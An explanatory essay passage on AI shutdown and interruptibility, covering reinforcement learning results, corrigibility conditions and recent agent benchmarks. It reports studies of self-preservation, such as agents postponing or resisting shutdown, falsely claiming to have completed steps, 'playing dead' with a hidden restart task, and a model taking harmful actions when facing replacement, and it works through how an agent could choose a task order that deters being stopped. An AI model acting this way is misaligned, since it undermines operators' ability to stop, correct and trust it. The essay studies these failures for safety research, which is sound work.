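An agent may also learn from the interruptions it experiences during training. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers cared more about the boxes outside.

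Whether it learns this depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two methods that keep a table with the estimated value of every action in every state. After each action, both methods move the estimate towards

reward + γ × (estimated value of the next action).

In Q-learning, "the next action" means the best one available, even if the agent does something else. In Sarsa, it means the action the agent actually takes. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an override that forces the agent to take some other action for a while. A forced action goes into Sarsa's estimates and lowers them, but it doesn't lower Q-learning's, which are calculated as if the agent will be free to choose the best action next time.

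Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states, which we can think of as rooms. An agent earns 0.9 per step by staying in the first room. It earns 1 per step by working in the second, but people interrupt it there at least half the time and make it do something that earns nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying in the first room is worth 1.8, while using the second is worth 2 without interruptions and less than 1.75 with them. A Q-learning agent learns the value of 2 for the second room, so it keeps going in, while a Sarsa agent learns to avoid it.

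Sarsa can be fixed with a simple change. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and this modified Sarsa both end up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt them again, a property they call *safe interruptibility*. The proofs cover pauses, not shutdowns, and assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action, so interruptions can't be so frequent that they prevent it from exploring.

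The difference depends on whether the method's updates include the forced actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes it to whether a method learns the value of the behaviour it is currently following. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this can't be the explanation, because the modified Sarsa learns this value and still ignores interruptions.

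Langlois and Everitt tested this in a grid where the agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa generally left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did evolution strategies, a method that tries out whole patterns of behaviour and favours those with the highest total reward.

Ignoring interruptions has a drawback, though. In another grid, an agent could drink a bottle of whisky, which earned a small reward but made many of its later moves random. The two agents that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it. An agent that assumes it will always be able to carry out its choices doesn't account for actions that would prevent it from doing so.

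These results offer little reassurance about language models. GRPO and similar methods are policy gradient methods, which directly adjust behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradient among the methods that aren't safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes fixes them. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can always be fixed easily.

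Orseau and Armstrong warned that leaving interrupted runs out of training would probably introduce a bias of its own, and the later experiment by Zavidnyi and colleagues supports this. When Zavidnyi and colleagues left out the responses that reached the limit, the model's accuracy with 64,000 tokens still fell by 19 points, presumably because only responses short enough to finish could earn a reward.

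### Agents that foresee a stop

Interruptions don't affect Q-learning because they never enter its estimates. An agent that plans with a model of the world may still take them into account. A warehouse robot that knows staff switch robots off in the rain can work out from the weather forecast that a trip outside may end early, even if it has never been interrupted. Similarly, a language-model agent may read in an email that its operator will shut it down at five o'clock. It can then compare plans that accept the shutdown with plans that avoid it, whatever learning method its developers used.

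An agent that plans can still be safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an idealized planner that can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this planner, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. It chooses the best plan as if nobody will override its actions. They also prove that an agent that accounts for interruptions when choosing the best plan is not, in general, safely interruptible. In the example with two rooms, such an agent stays in the first room.

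The answer therefore depends on whether the planner's model of the world includes the stop. Hudson objects that Orseau and Armstrong's approach works only if the agent's model leaves out both the agent itself and the shutdown signals. Developers probably could not guarantee that for an agent that reads its operator's messages.

An agent that ignores future interruptions might not be desirable. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off at two o'clock every night. Its owners would want it to prepare, for example by not starting a job at 1:55 that it can't safely leave. To do that, the robot has to foresee the interruption, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may require a completely different solution.

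If an agent foresees a stop, its incentive to resist again depends on how much credit it would lose. Hudson proposes a goal that gives the agent all its credit in advance. Under this goal, the agent cares only about the reward for its next action. That reward is the value the action would have under the original goal if the agent could refuse to stop without losing anything, plus a small bonus if it agrees to stop when asked.

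Suppose finishing a task is worth 100, unplugging the off switch costs 20, and the bonus is 1. The agent's options then have these rewards:

| | Agrees to stop if asked | Refuses to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 101 | 100 |
| Unplugs the switch | 81 | 80 |

The agent does best by leaving the switch alone and agreeing to stop. Its reward already includes everything it would have achieved by continuing, so a later shutdown doesn't reduce that reward, even if the agent has barely started and has produced nothing usable.

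This would work for completion-only tasks too, but the developers still have to get the agent to learn this goal. Hudson found that agents could learn it in two small grid experiments. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds tests with language models that write code. The models accepted shutdowns and changes of goal, and still performed well when nobody interfered. But they got the goal from their prompts, so the tests don't show whether training a language model on such a reward would give it that goal.

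## Tasks that are worth nothing until they are finished

A completion-only task, such as a proof, doesn't satisfy the first of the five premises, because nothing is usable until the last step. In the ten-hour example, the agent with the completion-only job resisted throughout, but it was certain to succeed. Many proof attempts fail, and an agent that will probably fail anyway loses little when somebody stops it.

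### The loss grows with the chance of success

In a completion-only task, V(t) is 0 until the end, so the interruption loss is

L(t) = p(t) × prize,

where p(t) is the agent's estimate, at time t, of its chance of finishing if it continues. Suppose the prize is 100 units and the chance climbs steadily from 20% to 95% over ten hours. The table sets this project beside the ten-hour translation with steady progress from the earlier example.

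| Hours worked | Chance of finishing the project | Loss on the project | Loss on the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 35% | 35 | 80 |
| 4 | 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 6 | 65% | 65 | 40 |
| 8 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Just before the end | 95% | 95 | Almost 0 |
| Finished | | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the agent on the doubtful project has a fifth as much to lose as the translator, even though its work is unusable until the project is finished and every translated page is usable. If resisting is worthwhile whenever the loss from interruption is above 40, the translator resists until hour 6, while the other agent starts resisting after about 2 hours and 40 minutes and continues until it finishes. The paperclip agent, which got full credit for each clip, had 1,000 units to lose at every hour.

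The table describes a project that goes well. An agent with sound estimates can't expect its chance of success to rise on average, because it would then have raised its estimate already. Of 100 projects that start with a 20% chance, about 20 will finish, so no more than about 21 can ever reach 95%. In the others, the chance falls, and so does the loss from interruption. An agent that decides at the outset whether to tamper with its off switch therefore faces an average loss of at most 20 units, and leaves the switch alone. An operator who tested the agent only at that point could wrongly conclude that it would also accept interruption just before finishing.

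Near the end of a task, an agent may be able to resist interruption just by asking for a few more minutes to finish, without disabling anything. If asking loses it 2 units of value but raises its chance of continuing by 90 percentage points, it gains by asking whenever an interruption would lose it more than about 2.2 units. In one test by Biyani and colleagues, a model confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

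If the remaining work uses resources, the loss from stopping rises more steeply as the project nears completion. When a project has a 20% chance of earning 100 units but still needs 15 units' worth of computing, stopping it loses an expected 5 units. Just before the end, the agent has already spent the 15 units, and stopping loses about 95.

The agent can also misjudge how hard the remaining work will be. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) models people who underestimate how tired they will get because they expect to feel later much as they feel now. In the model, these people start tasks that aren't worth doing and that have no value until finished, and they sometimes abandon the demanding ones partway, with no benefit for their effort. Such a person might object to an interruption while they still expect to finish, but would lose nothing if interrupted just before giving up.

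Software agents don't get tired, but they may be overconfident. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found that agents tend to praise their own work even when a human can see it is mediocre. An agent that believes it has a 60% chance of success when it really has a 20% chance will act as though it had 60 units to lose instead of 20.

Once the agent finishes, it has no reason left to resist interruption, provided its objective treats the task as closed. A strict maximizer might still want to recheck the proof, like the agent that kept recounting its clips. An agent on an open-ended anytime task never reaches that point. Cancelling the task should have the same effect as finishing it, because the agent then has nothing to gain by continuing. Of the six messages that Biyani and colleagues tried, the one announcing that the requesting team had cancelled the task produced the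 least non-compliance in all three sets of tests. This fits the prediction, though the messages also differed in other ways, such as how urgent they sounded.

### Indivisible by nature or by rule

A rocket that shuts down its engines at 90% of orbital speed falls back to Earth, and no contract or scoring rule can make that partial ascent useful as an orbit. But this applies only to the few minutes of the ascent. Before launch, the rocket can usually wait on the pad while people fix a fault. Even that pause can do harm if there is a deadline. Good opportunities to launch towards Mars come about once every 26 months, so a rocket delayed by a few weeks may have to wait two years.

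A half-built bridge is useless to drivers, but its piers stay in place and another crew can build on them. The unfinished work has value to whoever finishes it, but the first builder may not benefit. In 1898 an English court ruled on the case of a builder who had agreed to put up two houses and stables for £560 and ran out of money after doing £333 worth of work. The owner finished the buildings, and the court made the owner pay for materials the builder had left behind, but nothing more for the work.

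The value of the lemmas in an unfinished proof depends on the proof. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Mathematicians valued this result for years before Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved enough of the conjecture to complete the argument. An unfinished proof by contradiction may be worth much less, because its intermediate steps can describe an object that turns out not to exist. If a lemma is worth 10 units by itself, the whole proof is worth 100, and p is the chance of finishing, the interruption loss is 90 × p instead of 100 × p. An agent with a 95% chance of finishing therefore still faces an expected loss of 85.5 units, instead of 95.

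In a vaccine trial, the evidence builds up gradually. Suppose half the volunteers get the vaccine and half get a placebo. If only one of the first five infections is among the vaccinated, the vaccine looks promising, but a useless vaccine would do at least that well 19% of the time. If ten of the first 50 infections are among the vaccinated, that chance falls to about 1 in 80,000. The early data are worth something, but not enough to approve a vaccine. Investigators also decide in advance when they will analyse the data, because looking repeatedly and stopping at a good moment would give a useless vaccine more chances to appear effective by chance. This rule means the trial has fewer useful stopping points than it would if only the gradual build-up of evidence mattered.

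Software tests often impose a stricter rule. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a code fix as successful only if the final patch passes every test, including tests of features that worked before. A patch that handles three out of four faulty inputs scores 0, although some users might find it useful. A perfect patch that the agent never submits also scores 0.

Some patches work before the agent submits them. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and kept its files as they were. At 61 of those points, the files already passed the official tests. The users could have had a working fix, but an agent that gets credit only for submitting one would have received no credit.

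The same work can score very differently under different scoring rules. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had models continue another agent's work and checked each result against 8 to 17 criteria. With organized notes from the earlier work, GPT-5.4 met 92.8% of the criteria on average but all of them in only 52.1% of the tasks. Partial credit isn't always the fairer measure, since the one criterion a model misses may be the one that matters.

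Contracts can make work indivisible in the same way. In *Cutter v Powell*, which the English court of King's Bench decided in 1795, a ship's captain had promised a second mate thirty guineas (£31.50) if he served all the way from Jamaica to Liverpool. The mate died 49 days into the 68-day voyage, and his widow sued for a share of the money but got nothing. The usual pay was £4 a month, or about £8 for the voyage. Lord Kenyon, the chief justice, called the arrangement "a kind of insurance", reasoning that the mate had accepted the risk of getting nothing in return for the chance of a much larger sum.

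After seven weeks of Cutter's work as mate, the captain had already received most of its value, but Cutter had not yet secured any pay. On that day a mate on monthly wages would have had about £2.50 still to earn, while Cutter had £31.50 at stake. An agent whose objective copies this contract has a similar reason to resist being stopped before the task is finished.

An all-or-nothing rule can be softened without being abandoned. In 1952 an English court made a man pay for the decoration and furnishing of his flat, less £55 for faults in a bookcase and a wardrobe, instead of letting him refuse the remaining payment. If an agent's objective worked this way, an agent stopped with only small faults left to fix would get credit for the whole task, less a deduction for fixing them. It would therefore lose little by being stopped near the end, when an all-or-nothing rule would make the loss highest.

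### Splitting a task into milestones

Designers can also pay for a task in stages. Suppose a project has five stages that are certain to succeed, and each is worth 20 units as soon as it is complete. Between stages, the interruption loss is 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and finally 0. Within a stage it doesn't fall at all, because unfinished stages earn nothing. An agent stopped halfway through the third stage has secured 40 units and loses 60, made up as follows:

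- 10 units for the half of the stage it has done but hasn't been paid for.
- 10 units for the other half of the stage.
- 40 units for the two stages it hasn't started.

Shorter stages reduce only the loss of work already done. With 50 stages worth 2 units each, the agent never loses more than 2 units of unrewarded work, but halfway through the project it still has 50 units left to gain.

The effect of milestones is less obvious when the project may fail. Suppose each of the five stages has a 72.5% chance of success and any failure ends the project, so the chance of finishing is 20%. The table shows how the loss changes during each stage if that stage goes well.

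| Stage in progress | One payment of 100 at the end | Five payments of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises from 20 to 28 | Rises from 42 to 58 |
| 2 | Rises from 28 to 38 | Rises from 38 to 53 |
| 3 | Rises from 38 to 53 | Rises from 33 to 45 |
| 4 | Rises from 53 to 73 | Rises from 25 to 35 |
| 5 | Rises from 73 to 100 | Rises from 15 to 20 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 |

With five payments, the loss drops by 20 units each time the agent completes a stage. If the agent resists whenever the loss is above 40, it resists during the first stage, most of the second and the end of the third, but not after that. With one payment, it starts resisting during the third stage and doesn't stop.

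Milestones more than double the agent's loss from being interrupted at the start, because early stages now earn reward even if the project fails later. Designers can avoid this by making the rewards smaller. At about 9.5 units per stage, the project is worth 20 units at the start, as it was with a single reward. The loss then never exceeds 28 units, so this agent never gains by resisting.

The payments should match something of real use. In 1822 the High Court of Admiralty considered a voyage in which a ship delivered cargoes to several ports in turn, earning freight for its owners at each one. Losing the ship later would not undo the earlier deliveries, and under the general law the sailors were entitled to their wages up to the ship's arrival at each port of delivery, even if it was lost on the last leg.

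Some milestones seem valuable but aren't. An engineer at Anthropic asked a single Claude agent to build a program for making video games. The result seemed complete, with screens for designing levels and characters, but the characters didn't respond to the controls, so nobody could play the games. An agent credited for each screen would have had little to lose from being interrupted at that point, and might have stopped willingly even though the program didn't work. If the agent had instead wanted people to be able to play, building the screens would not have reduced what it stood to lose from an interruption.

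The engineer then divided a more ambitious version into ten rounds of work. Before each round, the building agent and a separate testing agent agreed on what "done" would mean, with 27 criteria for the third round alone. The testing agent then used the program as a customer would. People could play the resulting games, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. The testing agent had needed several adjustments, because at first it found real faults and then talked itself into approving the work.

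Some projects are harder to divide. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) contrasts a compiler that Claude built over about 2,000 sessions with a program that predicts properties of the Big Bang's afterglow. Each calculation in the afterglow program feeds into the next, so a small early error can shift everything after it. A payment for the first stage might reward work that is found to be wrong only at the fifth.

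### When somebody else can finish the job

An interrupted task isn't necessarily lost. The same agent may return to it, or another agent may take over from saved files and notes. If the successor has a chance s of finishing, and the agent cares only that the task gets done, its loss is

L = (p − s) × prize.

Replacing the agent causes no loss if its successor is as likely to succeed, as when a second robot could fetch the coffee equally well. If the successor is more likely to succeed, the agent should prefer to be replaced.

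When the same agent resumes after a pause, s is its chance of finishing. Chang and colleagues compared coding agents that worked on one task without interruption with agents that also had to work on four other unfinished tasks in between, each with its own files. The interrupted agents solved 11.5 percentage points fewer tasks on average, partly because they confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of their progress. For a prize of 100, an agent would lose about 11.5 units on average from such a pause, far less than from a shutdown near the end.

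A pause may do less harm if the agent stays on the same task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents with new instructions. On tasks that a model completed both with and without an added instruction, it needed slightly fewer actions when interrupted, which suggests that it built on its earlier progress instead of starting again.

Handing the work to a different agent is harder. KC and Budathoki gave successor agents the unfinished code either alone or with one of three records of the earlier work: the full log, a summary, or notes under fixed headings. At the 110 points where the code still needed finishing, three successor models completed 14 to 24% of the tasks from the files alone. When each model had the record that helped it most, they completed 24 to 28%. The full log also cut the typical number of steps by more than half,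 since successors didn't have to rediscover what the first agent had tried.

These figures don't show how much the original agent lost, because the main comparison is between ways of handing over, not between the successor and the original agent. But suppose an agent thinks it has a 60% chance of finishing and its successor has a 28% chance. The handover reduces the agent's loss from 60 units to 32, which is below the threshold of 40.

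Good notes make a successor more likely to finish the task. Mishra-Sharma recommends a progress file that records failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions otherwise try them again. Notes must also record what the agent has already done in the world. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. If somebody stops it after the payment, a successor that starts over may pay twice, and one that assumes the job is complete may never send the receipt.

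Requirements can also weaken when one agent hands work to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies safety conditions that one agent establishes and the next fails to treat as binding. In one example, a message calls a security review's approval "a formality" that shouldn't hold up the deadline. An agent that cares about the condition has a reason, possibly a good one, to doubt its successor.

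The agent's decision depends on what it believes about the successor. If both have a 90% chance of finishing but the agent thinks the successor has only a 30% chance, it acts as though it had 60 units to lose. Better notes won't help if the agent distrusts the successor's aims. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional tests in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. Claude strongly preferred to use ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left no other option. Those tests involved replacing the model rather than handing over one unfinished job, but an agent that distrusted its successor's values could object to a handover for the same reason.

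An agent may also value doing the work itself. Suppose its objective gives 40 units if anybody finishes the proof and another 60 if the agent does. If the agent and its successor each have a 90% chance of finishing, the agent expects 90 units from continuing and 36 from handing over, so it loses 54 by handing over. To remove that loss, designers would have to change the objective from "I finish the proof" to "the proof gets finished".

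## Half-finished work that is dangerous to leave

An unfinished proof is useless but harmless, while some other work leaves people worse off if it stops halfway than if nobody had started it. A surgeon who stops after the first incision leaves the patient with the original illness and an open wound. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane endangers its passengers and everyone behind it, even if the passengers are almost home. If a hospital applies only half of a change to its access rights, nurses may be unable to open their own patients' records.

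The first premise requires a usable product at every stopping point. Jobs that are dangerous to leave half-finished fall further short of this than a proof does, because their value V(t) drops below zero.

### A job that costs more to stop than it is worth

Suppose an agent needs ten hours to migrate a company's customer records, and the finished migration is worth 100 units. For the first three hours the agent only copies records, so stopping does no harm. From hour 3 to hour 7, the records are split between the old database and the new one, and the company can't process orders. At hour 7 the new database replaces the old one, and the agent spends the last three hours checking for errors.

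| Hours worked | Value if the work stops | Interruption loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 to 7 | −200 | 300 |
| 7 to 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Finished | 100 | 0 |

After an interruption at hour 5, the company loses the 100 units it would have gained and is left with 200 units of damage. The interruption loss is therefore 300 units, three times what the whole job is worth. If resisting raises the agent's chance of continuing by 50 percentage points, a penalty of just over 50 units deters it during the first three hours. During the next four hours, the penalty must be more than 150 units.

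These figures assume that the agent's objective counts the damage. An agent that gets credit only for finished migrations loses just 100 units if it is stopped at hour 5. It therefore has less reason to resist than an agent that cares about the company, so stopping readily isn't always a sign of good values.

Resistance can be the right choice here. Suppose the operator interrupts at hour 5 because another job needs the computer, and having it an hour sooner is worth 10 units to the company. If the agent could restore the old database in an hour, giving it that hour would save the company 200 units. An agent that cares about the people affected has a good reason to ask for the time, and the operator would want it to ask, since they may not know that the records are split.

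But the same request is a bad one if the agent is causing the problem. The operator may have noticed, for example, that the agent is attaching addresses to the wrong customers. Every further hour of its work, including any attempt at restoration, would then add 100 units of damage, so stopping at −200 is the best option left. The agent may not be able to tell that it is in this situation, since it would probably have avoided the mistake had it known.

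### Useful work can still be unsafe to leave

Whether a partial product is useful and whether it is safe to leave are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | Harmless to leave | Harmful to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Half of a translated manual | New access rights added, old ones not yet removed |
| Useless | Unfinished proof | Records split between two databases |

Half-finished work can be usable and still dangerous to leave. Suppose a hospital gives its staff new access rights before it removes the old ones. If the work stops between these steps, all the staff can do their jobs, but people who left the hospital last year can still read patients' records.

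A single number for the value of half-finished work can hide the harm it does. Suppose the new rights are worth 90 units to the staff, the exposed records harm the patients by 60, and the finished job is worth 100. V is then 30 and the interruption loss is 70. The agent has less to lose than it had at the start, so it may stop without resisting and leave the records exposed. The incentive argument is about whether an agent will let people stop it, and people may still regret stopping it.

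A car that has pulled over onto the hard shoulder is the opposite case. It is useless to a passenger still ten kilometres from home, but it is in a *safe state*, meaning people can leave it there without causing harm.

### Stopping whatever the consequences

Some researchers want stopping to be unconditional. Thornley defines the shutdown problem partly as designing agents that shut down when somebody presses the button, and the definition makes no exception for bad moments. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty for disobedience can ensure an agent never disobeys a shutdown command, because some task could always outweigh it. A penalty of just over 150 units is enough for the migration, but a migration that threatened ten times the damage would need a penalty of more than 1,050. The designer therefore has to rank the stop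 command above every other aim.

The main reason for such a strict rule is that people can't easily check what an agent tells them. An agent with a faulty objective may honestly report that stopping would be a disaster, and a deceptive agent has a strong incentive to say the same. If the agent may make exceptions to prevent harm, the switch is only as reliable as the agent's judgement of harm, and people may be pressing the switch because they doubt that judgement.

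Others regard sudden shutdown as a hazard in itself. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where material is under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power can release the toxic gas that the operators wanted to contain, so they have to shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. Under US workplace law, even when a court halts an operation because of imminent danger, the halt must be "safe and orderly", and the court may not exclude the workers needed to shut it down safely. Carey and Everitt (2023) similarly note in *Human Control* that directly switching off an AI system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous.

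Perez points out that Benavoli's solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can get things into a safe state after the agent stops. Under the strict rule, then, somebody else has to close the wound or restore the database. So the two views disagree mainly about cases where nobody else can do that in time.

In those cases, the answer depends on how far people trust the agent and on what it could do with the extra time. Suppose the agent asks at hour 5 for an hour to restore the old database. If its account is true, granting the hour saves 200 units. If it is false, the hour saves nothing and lets the agent do 1,000 units of damage. The operator should agree only if the account is more than 83% likely to be true. But if the operator limits the agent's access to the two databases, so that it can do at most 50 units of damage, the threshold falls to 20%.

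### Refusing, delaying, warning and winding down

An agent that doesn't stop at once may be doing one of several things. At hour 5 of the migration, they would look like this:

- *Refusing*: the agent continues the migration and intends to finish it.
- *Delaying*: the agent agrees to stop later and continues the migration in the meantime.
- *Warning*: the agent tells the operator that the records are split, then does what the operator decides.
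- *Winding down*: the agent abandons the migration, restores the old database and stops.

A warning takes the operator a few seconds to read and leaves the decision to them. It also deals with the most common innocent case, in which the person asking the agent to stop doesn't know what state the work is in. Winding down takes longer, but an agent that works only towards a safe state has given up the task, so it isn't resisting the interruption.

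Delay is the hardest to judge, because an agent that asks for another hour every hour is in effect refusing. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models in simulated conversations in which a person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to go ahead with its own shutdown. In the main set of scenarios, the agent had to carry out the step itself. Agents that avoided it usually agreed and then put it off or returned to other work, and in 82% of these cases the step never happened. When the step was already scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent interfered, fewer than half of the agents that objected or interfered prevented it.

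The label an agent chooses for its response isn't a reliable guide either. Biyani and colleagues studied the reasons agents gave for not stopping in recorded sessions with software developers. In 18.5% of the responses that counted as non-compliant, the agent selected the option to postpone even though it had agreed to stop and had mentioned no unfinished work.

Machinery standards distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop, in which the machine comes to rest before the power goes off. Perez describes both on escalators. An ordinary stop slows the steps gently, while the emergency button halts them at once and can injure riders if somebody presses it needlessly. An operator could have the same two commands for an agent. The agent would wind down unless the operator decided that waiting was more dangerous than stopping at once and chose the emergency stop.

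An agent's permission to wind down its work before shutting down needs a time limit. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, treat shutdown as reaching one of a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. People can restrict the set to harmless shutdowns and build in a time limit. Without that limit, an agent could resist for a while and still meet the definition, as long as it eventually shut down.

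Gunter and colleagues also prove a bound on how long this takes. Suppose nearly optimal agents in one setting reach a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, agents that are close enough to optimal take fewer than N + 1, unless they "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but that they can leave. An agent might restore the database and close its window but leave behind a scheduled task that restarts the agent.

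### Three conditions for following a shutdown instruction

Carey and Everitt define what it takes for an agent to follow shutdown instructions properly. In their model, the agent acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the agent responds. H = 0 means that the person asks, and S = 0 means that the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created. U is the value of the outcome to the person, with 0 as a neutral level, and U₀ is what that value would be if the agent shut down. P stands for probability and E for expected value. The three conditions are as follows:

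- **Obedience.** The agent shuts down if somebody asks it to: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that this must hold even if we imagine a request in circumstances where nobody would normally make one.
- **Vigilance.** The person asks for a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping: if E[U | what the person knows] < E[U₀ | what the person knows], then H = 0. The agent has to ensure this with probability 1, for example by not deceiving the person.
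- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down does no harm: E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the agent does the person no harm on average. If continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the expected outcome is at least as good as shutting down. Caution ensures that shutting down is no worse than neutral.

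Carey and Everitt need the third condition because, without it, an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the migrating agent deletes the old records as it goes, so nobody can restore the old database. At hour 5 the operator discovers a fault in the new one that will make the finished job cost the company 150 units. Stopping would cost it 200. A vigilant operator lets the agent continue, and the agent never has to disobey or lie. The company still ends up 150 units worse off than if the migration had never started.

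They also examine Alexander Turner's test of human control, which is roughly whether the agent would still do as people wanted if they changed their minds. They prove that an agent passes this test exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance, provided that the change of mind doesn't make people less vigilant. An agent can pass without caution, so people may fully control the switch and still be unable to use it safely.

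The model contains a single shutdown decision, but Carey and Everitt note that each moment of a longer task can be treated as a separate decision. Caution then requires that V(t) never drop below zero, so the interruption loss, W(t) − V(t), can never exceed W(t), the final value the agent expects. A completion-only task such as a proof meets this requirement, because stopping halfway leaves nothing worse than an unfinished proof. The migration does not meet it from hour 3 to hour 7, when V(t) is negative.

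Read strictly, the condition would also forbid surgery, because every operation has moments when an abrupt stop would injure the patient. Carey and Everitt write that an agent being shut down should ideally "responsibly return control back to the user", which suggests a solution. If an operation counts as shut down only after the surgeon has closed the wound, the patient may be no worse off than before. Whether the condition is met then depends largely on how the designers define shutdown, and a definition that lets the agent do more work first also gives it more room to delay.

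The formula is also weaker than the idea behind it. Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without harm, but the formula uses an expected value, so good outcomes can offset harmful ones. If a shutdown had a 90% chance of leaving 30 units of value and a 10% chance of leaving 200 units of damage, the expected value would be 7 and the agent would count as cautious.

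Utility indifference compensates the agent for being stopped, but it doesn't make the agent cautious. A fully compensated agent has no reason to avoid a plan that would be disastrous to stop halfway. Carey and Everitt show that the method meets the conditions only under several assumptions, including that shutting down would be harmless whatever the agent had done.

Designers who want to impose caution directly must specify what counts as harm, which requires knowing what people value. If they knew that exactly, they would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. Carey and Everitt accept this difficulty and suggest approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

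### Choosing an order that is costly to stop

In many jobs, the order in which the agent does the work determines when it is dangerous to stop. Suppose an agent is changing the access rights in a hospital with ten departments. Each department takes two half-hour steps, one to remove the old rights and one to add the new ones, and its staff can't open any records in between. A department with its new rights is worth 10 units to the hospital, and a department without any rights is worth -20.

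The agent could finish each department before it starts the next, or it could remove all the old rights first and then add all the new ones. Both orders use the same 20 steps, take ten hours and produce the same result.

| Hours worked | One department at a time: value if stopped | Loss | All removals first: value if stopped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 200 |
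| 5 | 50 | 50 | −200 | 300 |
| 7.5 | 50 | 50 | −50 | 150 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An agent that works through one department at a time is never more than half an hour from a point where everybody has access. If it removes all the old rights first, then halfway through the job it needs another five hours to reach such a point, assuming that restoring old rights takes as long as adding new ones.

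An agent could choose the second order for that reason. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the administrators will want the computer for something else at hour 5. If the agent works department by department, the administrators will stop it in that case, so the expected value of the job is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85. If it removes all the old rights first, they will see that stopping it would leave the whole hospital without records, and the chance that they stop it may be only 2%. The expected value is then 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 200 = 94.

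The agent gains 9 units by choosing the dangerous order, even though it counts all the harm an interruption would do. It can gain this without valuing its own survival or lying to anybody. The agent does better with the dangerous order as long as the chance of being stopped despite that choice is below 5%. If the agent got credit only for the finished job and lost nothing for the harm, the dangerous order would be worth 98 to it and the other order 70, a gain of 28. Counting partial work and its harm therefore removes about two-thirds of the incentive in this example.

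This kind of resistance is easy to miss because it happens before anyone asks the agent to stop. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only what agents do after a request to stop. An agent would score as fully compliant if it had persuaded its operator never to ask, or had made stopping too disruptive for the operator to request.

### Telling need from pretext

An operator does not need to know an agent's motives to see that stopping a job would be harmful. It is harder to tell whether the agent could have kept the job safe to stop, and whether it needs the time it asks for.

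The first thing to check is whether the agent's plan made stopping more dangerous than it had to be. Every surgeon has to make an incision, so we can't infer anything about the surgeon from the danger of stopping there. The hospital's agent, however, had an equally fast alternative that would have left at most one department without access. Choosing the worse order doesn't prove bad intent, since the agent may have overlooked the risk or expected to save time by grouping similar steps. The choice looks more suspicious if the agent knew about the alternative and didn't mention the risk before it started.

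The operator can also offer to have somebody else restore the access rights. An agent concerned only about the staff should accept if the other person is equally capable. If it insists on doing the work itself, it should be able to explain what the other person would get wrong.

If the agent gets its extra time, the operator should check what it does as well as what it reports. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents promised to take the required step and never did in 35% of the cases the researchers call self-preservation. In another 9%, they claimed to have taken a step that they hadn't. Somebody who reads only the conversation could mistake either for compliance. If the agent were really winding down, the operator would see departments regain access one after another in the hospital's own systems.

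Developers can also run the same scenario twice with one fact changed. Zhang and colleagues asked coding agents to uninstall themselves and delete their memory. The agents resisted in 10% of runs, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. The agents stood to lose the same amount in both versions, so the difference seems to come from concern for the notes. The benchmark counts both as self-preservation regardless of the agent's reasons, but many clinics would want an agent to hesitate before deleting their only copy.

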